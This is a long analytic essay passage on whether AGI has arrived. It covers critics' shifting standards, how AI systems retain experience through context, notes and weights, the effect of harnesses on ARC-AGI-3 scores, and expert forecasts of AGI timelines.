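Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of holding "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". Plenty of past cases support the charge. People considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect until a computer mastered it. John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", reputedly joked that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people for decades considered the Turing test nearly impossible to pass, and passing it a strong sign of AGI. In 2025, people who had chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time, and the critics mostly moved on to other tests.

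Dropping a test can be reasonable. If a chess program turns out to be useless for everything else, people have learned that chess measures less than they thought. The critic should then say, before the next system comes out, what the old test missed and what result would count next. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of failing to do this, because Marcus helped to write the Hendrycks definition but answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The tasks do set a high standard, but Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on them at the end of 2024, ten months before the Hendrycks definition came out, and specified then that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus can fairly be criticized for having two standards, but he didn't invent the harder one in response to Astra.

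The opposite charge fits the announcements of September 2026 better. Brockman didn't try to show that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had anything to do with the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept for its mission. A declaration of AGI would once have triggered a clause in that agreement, but a fixed term had replaced the clause. Declaring AGI therefore no longer had contractual consequences for OpenAI, but it was still useful publicity, and both OpenAI and Nvidia profit when people believe that AGI has arrived.

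Critics who demand lasting learning from AI today are applying an old standard. In 1950, Turing listed "learn from experience" among the things people said machines would never do, and Wang made adaptation the core of his definition long before language models could hold a conversation. The demand that a machine never repeat itself after a restart has no precedent in these definitions, and AIXI, the ideal agent under one of them, would repeat itself after every restart.

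## Whether AI systems can learn lastingly from their own experience

If a woman who is allergic to nuts uses the same chat assistant for a year, what she tells it can end up in three places: the context of a single chat, notes that the software saves and loads into later chats, and the model's weights, which change if the company trains the model on her conversations.

### The context of a single run

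During a chat, the software stores the text and the intermediate results the network computed for each word, and the model can use both to produce later words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the effect in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). When he writes an essay with a language model, its first few paragraphs are bad. He rewrites each one and shows the model his version, and after about four paragraphs its suggestions become good. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the improvement is lost when the session ends.

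Keeping everything in the context also gets expensive. Imagine a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for every word. At two bytes per number, each word takes up

2,048 × 80 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

and the weights take up 140 billion bytes. After about 427,000 words, a single chat needs more memory than the model itself. (The sizes are invented but realistic.) O'Neill and Partridge, in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, conclude from this growth that a system which keeps learning has to move what it learns into the weights.

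When the context fills up, the software often replaces the older text with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, a programming assistant, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

### Notes and memory files

Notes remain after a chat ends because the software stores them as text. When a new chat begins, the software loads all of them or searches for those that seem relevant.

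Relying on saved notes can fail if the model never writes the right note, if the search doesn't find it, or if the model can't use it. In *DyadMem*, models did much better when they were given the right memories, so the first two failures are probably the bigger problem at present. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write and use their own memories, with a penalty for length so that the notes still fit into the context. Its author admits that the penalty might make the notes too dense for people to read, and hadn't tested the idea in an experiment.

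### Changing the weights

Experience that has changed the weights affects every later run, without taking up any context. The main difficulty is that new training can destroy old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even a network with two weights can do it. Let

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, the network should answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and it does so with both weights, w₁ and w₂, at 1. In task B, it should answer 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on task B alone lowers w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 1, because the second input is 0, so w₂ has no effect. The network now gets task B right but answers 1 on task A. Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the training on task B raised w₂. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, provided someone has kept them and has the computing power to train on them again.

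*What are the real problems of continual learning?* also discusses loss of plasticity, in which a heavily trained network becomes worse at learning new things. It also notes that researchers can sometimes recover an earlier task by retraining only the output layers, so some skills that seem lost are still in the network. Its author thinks the field spent years on the wrong problems. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) makes a similar complaint. Most research has been on programs that learn to recognize new categories without losing the old ones, such as one that knows cats and dogs and must then learn horses. The paper argues that methods developed for this often fail elsewhere, for example in robotics or when tasks shift gradually instead of arriving one at a time.

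A company that wanted its assistant to learn from a year of chats would also have to decide which chats to learn from. Some users are wrong, some are joking, and some would try to teach the model something harmful. The woman may also not want her medical details in weights that serve everyone else. O'Neill and Partridge argue that remembering gets harder as the range of things a system has to remember grows, so they expect many specialized models instead of one that learns everything. They work for Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, so that future would suit their employer.

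Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether any of this works, because they test a system only once. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains in a conference talk that everyone discusses how smart AI agents are but hardly anyone discusses how much they learn. Asawa's benchmark designs test whether an agent becomes more efficient at querying a database and what happens when the facts it has learned change. Such tests need to compare the agent with a fresh copy. If an agent scores 70% on its twentieth task and a copy that skipped the first nineteen scores 68%, experience has added only two percentage points.

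### AlphaStar's 60,000 years

In the essay against scaling, Bouchard cares most about sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The essay's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned from a large collection of human games. According to Bouchard, it then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time (many games at once, obviously) to reach Grandmaster level, the game's top league. For a human professional, Bouchard assumes 16 hours of play a day from birth to the age of 35:

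35 × 16/24 = 23.3 years

60,000 / 23.3 ≈ 2,570

The arithmetic is right, and Bouchard's "more than 2,500x" is deliberately generous to the machine. A professional who had played ten hours a day for five years would have about 2.1 years of practice, which would make the ratio nearly 29,000.

The comparison leaves out part of each learner's preparation. The player has a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years, and AlphaStar had the human games, which Bouchard doesn't count. The ratio also describes how one program learned one game by changing its weights. It doesn't apply to a language model that reads the rules of an unfamiliar card game and then plays it reasonably well, because that model learns from what is in its context and starts with a great deal of knowledge about games.

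A company could also pay for the 60,000 years once and copy the result. Bouchard answers that many skills lack enough data to learn from, since therapists, for instance, rarely record their sessions, and that the world keeps changing. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because it played in the Grandmaster league, whose members number only 200 in each region and so met the program repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if the program doesn't adapt to its opponents. Bouchard thinks AlphaStar would have the advantage over a human in five games played in one sitting, but that the human would have it over 100 games played in a month.

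In the comments, a reader called Matrice argued that most of Bouchard's points come down to a lack of continual learning. Bouchard replied that a system could update itself continually and still need thousands of times more experience than a person. This is correct, so the essay's standard is stricter than the one in the revised restart argument, which doesn't specify how fast a system has to learn.

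Another commenter, David Mathers, questioned Bouchard's statement that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Mathers, who has a PhD in philosophy, said Claude had raised a clever objection to one of his unpublished ideas, and he was fairly sure the objection wasn't in the literature. Bouchard's statement has since become outdated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. But a model can produce such a proof with fixed weights, so the proof is evidence of the model's ability to reason, not of lasting learning.

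### Learning on the job

Patel's case is more practical. He has probably spent over 100 hours building small tools with language models, for jobs like tidying up transcripts and picking clips from his interviews, and he rates the results five out of ten. His human editors weren't perfect at first either, but they noticed what he and the audience liked and became extremely good. A model may start out better than the average person, but in Patel's experience no amount of feedback makes it improve the way an employee does.

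He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions based on what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the third student, but no student learns to play this way, however good the instructions get.

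The comparison works well for skills that people can't put into words, such as riding a bicycle, which no one learns by reading. It works less well for a model that writes text or code. Such a model already has the basic skill, and a note like "cut the host's jokes when they run over ten seconds" may be all it needs to do the job better. It is unclear how much of an editor's skill can be written down in such notes, but Patel's hundred hours are evidence that some of it can't, at least for the models of early 2025.

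Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn on the job by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. He thinks current systems are worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. These are differences of degree, and he says both are shrinking. He also suspects that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's problem with transcripts, and that companies don't offer it as an easy feature, which would mean that systems seem unable to learn partly because of companies' product decisions.

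Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that the change might come gradually. A company could add a round of training on recent work every week, and later every day, before anyone found a more elegant method. A person who sleeps on a problem doesn't strictly update continuously either, so a daily round might be enough for many jobs, though each round would still carry the risk of forgetting.

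### Whether a model can imitate a learner

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has long held that machines should learn from the results of their own actions. Bouchard lists him with Chollet and LeCun among the prominent researchers who doubt that scaling up language models will soon produce AGI. A language model spends most of its training predicting what people wrote, so it learns how people talk about their experience without having any of its own. A defender of language models might hope this is enough, because a model that imitates people well should also imitate how they learn.

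In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that a network can't learn how to keep learning by imitation. He imagines a network that watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout. The program begins with random moves and improves over a million steps, each of which adjusts its weights, while the network learns to predict the program's next move. Then someone freezes the network's weights and lets it continue on its own. To imitate the program, the network would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes using only the temporary activity inside it. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the program's learning rule and run it, but Byrnes thinks a practical one can't, because the only feasible way to find out the result of a million learning steps is to carry them out, which is no longer imitation.

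Byrnes also distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man looks up a safety rule about pulsed lasers but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before the database was of any use. Similarly, Byrnes predicts that a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed would fail to extend the subject, even with several linear algebra textbooks in its context.

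His reason is that a network's layers limit how many successive steps it can take in one pass. A network with 80 layers processes each word in at most 80 successive steps, and no step can use the result of a later layer. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so a reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. If understanding the textbook takes more successive steps than the network has layers, the network can't do it in one pass, and its weights don't change before the next pass.

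One commenter answered that a model gets around this limit by writing down its reasoning, because each word it writes goes back in at the first layer. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 words performs up to 80,000 sequential steps. But only the chosen word gets from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, that is at most 17 bits per pass, whereas the network's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers. Byrnes replied that the model's own explanation is only more text, and that if the model can't understand eigenvectors from any textbook in 80 steps, it can't understand them from its notes either. The commenter thought that training might teach a model to write explanations that suit its first layers, and added that improving AI itself might not require any new subject as deep as linear algebra.

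Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes's argument is strong against training by imitation alone, but current models also go through reinforcement learning, which could reward them for learning during a long run. He doesn't claim that language models can never become superintelligent, and he expects somebody to invent a full continual learner eventually.

Other researchers are working on faster ways to change weights. A reader of Byrnes's post mentions Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026. LoRA, an older method, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. For a layer with a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might learn two thin tables of 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which together have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. It then adds their product to the large table. Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network to produce the thin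 tables directly, without the usual round of fine-tuning. Byrnes doesn't count this as the kind of continual learning he means, in which each new piece of learning can build on earlier ones without limit. But Doc-to-LoRA does make it less plausible that new information has to stay outside the weights until a company retrains its model.

### What retained experience did on ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence on how much memory matters comes from a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. A player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The levels get harder, and what a player learns on one helps on the next. Models did very badly at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On July 24, 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC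 Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compact the conversation when it gets long. "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

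| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With the setting held constant, the adapter raised the score by 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Each comparison used the same model with the same weights, so the gain must come from how the harness handled what had happened earlier in the game. On the games that both harnesses solved, the model also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

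OpenAI had already explained part of this in July. It said that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had a record of its actions but not of its reasons for them. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts Sol's overall score with these settings at 38.3%. Lost reasoning can't be the whole explanation for Astra, however. Even with effort set to "none", when there should be little reasoning to preserve, the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The longer record of the game itself probably accounted for much of that increase.

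The adapter's scores are a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since OpenAI's customers can use the same features, but the Standard scores are fairer for ranking models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's score on the Standard harness. Chollet accepts that companies will test with different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost.

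Later claims go further. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that stored each game's history in a text file, which Opus 5 could search and analyse with small programs. The 99.95% score would be more than three times ARC Prize's verified result for the same model, but Strands Agents was testing its own software, and the two scores are comparable only if the games were the same. The page also mentions a 100% score for Opus 5 with an Nvidia harness. If these results are confirmed, plain files can do most of what OpenAI's hidden reasoning state did for Astra.

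Astra also learned from little experience. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Bouchard's ratio of 2,500 therefore doesn't hold for every kind of learning by AI, though Bouchard could object that Astra's enormous training should count too, as it might under Chollet's formula. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Astra's result is evidence against that for small, unfamiliar games, but these have fixed rules and definite goals, as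 ARC Prize says, and most work doesn't.

Astra's notes are also relevant to Byrnes's argument. The model invented a compact notation for each game and used it on later moves. Part of a plan, for example, might be written "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". So a model with fixed weights can write down concepts it has just worked out and understand them later. But the mechanics of a puzzle game are much simpler than linear algebra, and probably well within what 80 layers can handle.

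### Copies with different histories

In another test, Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added others for fighting and for predicting the patrols. A copy playing a different game would have written different programs. If an operator kept both sets of files and gave both copies a new maze, the copy with the maze programs would presumably do better at first. This would be a version of the two-copy test that counts the files as part of each copy's state. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include such a test because it measures learning within a game, not whether playing earlier games improves performance in later ones.

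Training gives clearer evidence of lasting divergence. The Olmo 3 models all began as copies of one base model, but different training left them with different skills and very different amounts of variety in their answers. These differences are stored in the weights, so they persist across restarts. But engineers chose what each model was trained on and when training ended, so the process is closer to schooling than to learning from one's own experience.

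Continual learning needn't make copies of an AI more individual. Patel points out that machines could pool what all their copies learn. A company might have 10,000 copies work in different offices during the day, combine their experience overnight, and start them all from the same new weights the next morning. Each copy would retain lessons even from jobs it had never done, but all the copies would again be identical. This would satisfy someone who objects that AI doesn't learn, but not someone who objects that its copies aren't individuals.

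### Whether step 2 is true of present systems

Step 2 of the revised restart argument, that experience does not lastingly improve the machine, is true of a model with fixed weights and no saved notes, whatever it learns during a run, but false of the same model with files that help it with later tasks. The earlier test was about what the whole system retains, so an improvement counts even if it is only in the files. A system that does its job better in June because of something it wrote down in May has learned in the sense that matters to an employer.

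Byrnes's example of the man with the database shows the limit of this defence. Files help a system that already understands most of what they contain. There is good evidence that notes and longer contexts can give a system the rules of a new game or the preferences of a new boss, but hardly any that they can give it a whole new field of knowledge. Changing the weights could do that in principle, since training has already taught models entire subjects, but doing it safely and repeatedly from everyday experience is still a research problem.

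The revised argument therefore still stands as a claim about degree, that present systems retain too little of their own experience for work that takes months. Patel has suggested testing this by hiring an AI as a video editor and checking after six months whether it understands the channel, the audience and its employer's taste as well as a human editor would by then.

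## From a missing ability to a forecast of decades

If an AI video editor failed Patel's six-month test, he would learn that it lacks an ability human editors have, but not whether engineers will take two years or fifty to supply it. To reach premise 4, that AGI is decades away, a critic needs a further claim about how long that will take. Some critics support this claim by arguing that a necessary principle is still undiscovered, or by citing earlier forecasts that failed. Others count the things that all have to go right, or point out how slowly economies change.

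### A missing principle

Csaba Veres, who posted on the EA Forum as cveres, argued in 2022 that AI researchers had misread the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Early AI ran on explicit symbols and rules and never became general. Deep learning did much better without them, and researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton took this as evidence that the mind doesn't run on symbols either. Veres rejected that inference because networks also write good Python, and nobody concludes from this that Python has no grammar.

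Veres also considered hybrid systems, since many experts already thought that deep learning would need a new kind of symbolic component for planning and abstract reasoning. They expected these hybrids to beat the old symbolic programs because they believed deep learning had shown how thinking works. Veres had just disputed that belief, so in *My argument against AGI* he saw "only faith and marketing" behind the idea that hybrids would lead to AGI.

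Commenters objected that the brain is also a network of neurons, yet it handles symbols. Veres agreed, and conceded that artificial networks can carry out symbolic computations too, as some early ones did, though those generalized poorly. But he said that brains differ from artificial networks in many ways, and that the usual method for adjusting an artificial network's weights is biologically implausible. When a commenter asked which of these differences stops artificial networks from handling symbols, Veres had no biological explanation. This makes it hard to estimate how long the necessary discovery will take, because it isn't clear what has to be discovered.

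If Veres is right, people have one less reason to expect AGI soon, but they can't work out an arrival date from that. He later wrote that AGI might come in 500 years, through advances nobody can imagine yet, but he didn't derive that number from anything.

Part of his argument was testable. Veres told one commenter that writing complex code, unlike writing simple programs, requires symbolic reasoning, and he thought deep learning struggled with tasks like planning, where it has few examples to copy. In November 2026, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The lines are in Lean, a language in which software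 checks every step. Either the model did the kind of reasoning Veres had in mind, or such proofs don't need it. Veres could reply that the model had help, because Lean is itself a symbolic program of the classical kind. In that case, the kind of hybrid he doubted in 2022 was working by 2026.

Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. He argued that AGI needs a successor to language models, and that even if someone found it tomorrow, getting from the first idea to a working AGI would almost certainly take more than seven years. A commenter answered that today's kind of language model was the subject of a paper or two in 2018, and that seven years later companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on such models, which could solve mathematical olympiad problems. Bouchard replied that they still weren't AGI, and that even people who expected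 them to get there were allowing another two to seven years, or 9 to 14 years from 2018. That's a fair reply, although it relies on a single example.

The odds themselves are harder to defend. Bouchard claimed a confidence "upwards of 95%" in the forecast. Suppose that leaves a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and that AGI by 2032 would then have a 20% chance. The total is already

0.05 × 0.20 = 1%

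which is ten times the figure Bouchard gave. To get down to 1 in 1,000, a forecaster has to be nearly certain that no other route exists, and an argument about one missing principle can't provide that.

### Earlier forecasts that failed

Veres's other reason was historical. He quoted a 1960 paper in which the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was impressed that a program proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as high school students in Brooklyn. Licklider also reported an estimate for the US Air Force that "it would be 1980 before" machines alone did much thinking of military significance. Veres says people make the same argument today, that AGI can't be far off because there has been so much progress.

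The quotation is a weaker example than he suggests. "It would be 1980 before" is as much an earliest date as a promise, and Licklider added that it might be 10 or 500 years until machines could think alone. But plenty of other predictions failed more clearly. Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would take over radiologists' jobs within five years. Mounk, the interviewer in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, remembers someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and promising that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

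Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how much this record is worth. Count every year since the field began in 1956 as an attempt to build AGI, and let N be the number of years without success. The chance of success within the next k years is then

k / (N + k + 1)

With N = 70, the chance of AGI within the next 20 years is 20/91, or 22%, and it reaches 50% only after 71 years. So a long run of failures supports long timelines but leaves a substantial chance of an early success. The rule is probably too generous, because in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance within the first year. A 2021 report by Tom Davidson starts from more cautious assumptions. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the report's central estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, and stresses that the history of AI is short and investment is growing quickly. Both calculations treat AI as a black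 box that hasn't worked yet, so anyone who knows something about how AI works should adjust them.

Pessimistic forecasts have failed too. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers planned for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites this as a forecast that relied too much on the methods of its day, since later systems learned to do things no programmer had planned. A failed forecast is mainly evidence against the method behind it. The optimists of 1960 generalized from a few impressive programs, so their failure should worry people who do the same now. Ray Kurzweil used a different method in 1999. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, extended the trend in computer hardware, and predicted human-level AI in 2029, a forecast that is still too early to judge.

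### Ten steps that all have to succeed

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders forecast the arrival of AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They divide the path to it into ten required steps and estimate the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones succeed.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
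| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Far more chips and electric power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first three steps alone bring the chance down to 3.8%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say openly that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a small number. It also gives a very unstable one:

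| Chance of each of ten steps | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Few people could say whether a step such as "we invent the algorithms" should have a probability of 0.7 or 0.8, yet using 0.8 instead of 0.7 in every row nearly quadruples the result.

The steps also depend on one another. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be fast, with a 0.95 chance of each step, or slow, with a 0.25 chance. Someone who looks at any single step and doesn't know which world this is should give it 0.6. Multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%, but the true chance of all ten is about

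½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.25¹⁰ = 30%

or fifty times as much. Success at the first step is a sign of being in the fast world, so the second step should get 0.80, the third 0.90, and later ones more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know this, and say that they used conditional probabilities throughout. For example, they think chip factories will go up much faster in a world that already has the algorithms. Whether they raised their numbers enough is difficult to check, because people find it hard to imagine nine successes and then judge the tenth as if the nine had really happened.

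Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote about the paper in an EA Forum post, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. A reader objected in the comments that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For instance, very efficient algorithms need fewer chips. The reader compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average, which gives 1/32 instead of the correct 1/2. The reader later conceded that the section on running costs allows for algorithms better than the brain's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional, which accounts for dependence between areas but only partly for strength in one making up for weakness in another.

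They had a better answer to the reader's view that thousands of copies practising in parallel would learn quickly. That works for Go, but a driving program has to cover millions of miles on real roads, often with people supervising it, because simulations are imperfect and crashes are expensive. One of the two couldn't picture an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children, though he conceded that it might first become excellent at AI research and then need far less practice.

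Their result supports premise 4 only for this demanding milestone. They gave much higher odds for the years after 2043. A war or a new law might also delay AGI by three years without preventing it. Such a delay would matter only if AGI would otherwise have arrived shortly before the deadline.

Nick Beckstead, who announced the Future Fund's competition in 2022, used almost the same milestone, with the same $25 an hour, and put the chance at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. He described these as his own betting odds, not the output of a model. He based them on several considerations, including Davidson's 8% by 2036, continued progress in hardware, and deep learning, which impressed him enough that he couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years. He gave each year of the 2020s about twice the weight of each year of the 2090s. That corresponds to roughly a 1% chance per year at first, falling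 slowly to half of that, which adds up to about 20% by 2043.

The fund offered $1.5 million to anyone who could move its 2043 figure below 3% or above 75%, but FTX, the company behind the fund, went bankrupt before the competition ended. Beckstead's estimate was fifty times the later 0.4%. A disagreement about how closely the steps are linked can produce a gap that large by itself, as the example of the two worlds shows.

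### Slow growth and bottlenecks

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) doesn't rely on a missing ability. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, expected AI to do all remote work eventually. He put the chance of that at 30% within ten years and 50% within about 20.

Erdil started by estimating the revenue AI would earn if it did all the work that people can do from home. Such jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide figure might be $30 trillion, or $20 trillion after allowing for countries with fewer such jobs. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach that level in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion in annual revenue every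 quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. He chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

A simple calculation suggests that the exact figure of 30% matters, although Erdil wrote that it didn't, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. Suppose revenue has to double seven more times and the first doubling takes a year.

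| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Years until the seventh doubling |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (growth by a constant amount) | 127 |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years, so the forecast of decades depends on how sharp the slowdown is. The history of the internet is at best a rough guide to that.

His second estimate of 20 years came from computing power. He assumed that AI would at first need about as much of it as the human brains it replaces. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, everyone on Earth together performs about 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed 4 × 10²¹, as much as four million people. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual pace and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, their total computing power would exceed that of all human brains in about 20 years.

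The assumption seems odd because computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people. Erdil replied that this advantage shrinks as tasks get closer to what brains evolved for. He estimated the advantage at about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for the web research that AI agents did in 2025. He also estimated that AI companies earned roughly $10,000 a year for each high-end chip in use, about what the world economy produces per person. But this figure reflects what customers paid in 2025 more than what later systems can do with the same chip.

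The forecast could be wrong if AI takes over AI research before other jobs and sets off an intelligence explosion of the kind Chollet argued against. Erdil doubted this would happen because a researcher's job is messier than writing code, and because experiments need chips and data as well as ideas. He called these arguments "not very strong" and put the chance of such an explosion within ten years at about 10%. Critics add that he paid little attention to how fast AI might think. A civilization whose people all thought 50 times more slowly would presumably invent things much more slowly than ours, so AI that thinks 50 times faster than people might speed up invention, even with the same laboratories.

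Erdil has since moved his dates closer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that by late November Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The questions aren't identical to those of 2025, but 14 years is no longer "multi-decade". His dates also vary widely by milestone. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier median for US economic growth passing 5% a year as 2055 to 2060.

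The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in separating ability from effect. He calls AI a "normal technology", meaning one perhaps as important as electricity. According to Mounk, he thinks a more capable AI would face so many bottlenecks that it would take decades, not months or years, to change the economy. This is a good reason to expect slow effects, but it is relevant to the date of AGI only if the definition of AGI requires those effects. Beckstead's definition did, though most ability-based definitions don't.

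### What forecasters expected in 2026

Large surveys of experts give the longest timelines. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked more than 2,700 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. In answer to a separate question, they gave an even chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers did not consider their answers carefully.

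The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel of experts in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date if that happens was 2050, which amounts to only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its typical expert underestimates progress.

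In July 2026, the community forecast on the site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To count, the system must pass a long Turing test with expert judges, answer hard exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car, so the forecast includes some physical skill.

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others run, forecasts an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder. It arrives when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their dates had moved slightly earlier again.

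People who think AI will speed up its own development give the earliest dates. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) covers an interview in which Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year unless companies slow down. In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%.

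| Who | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
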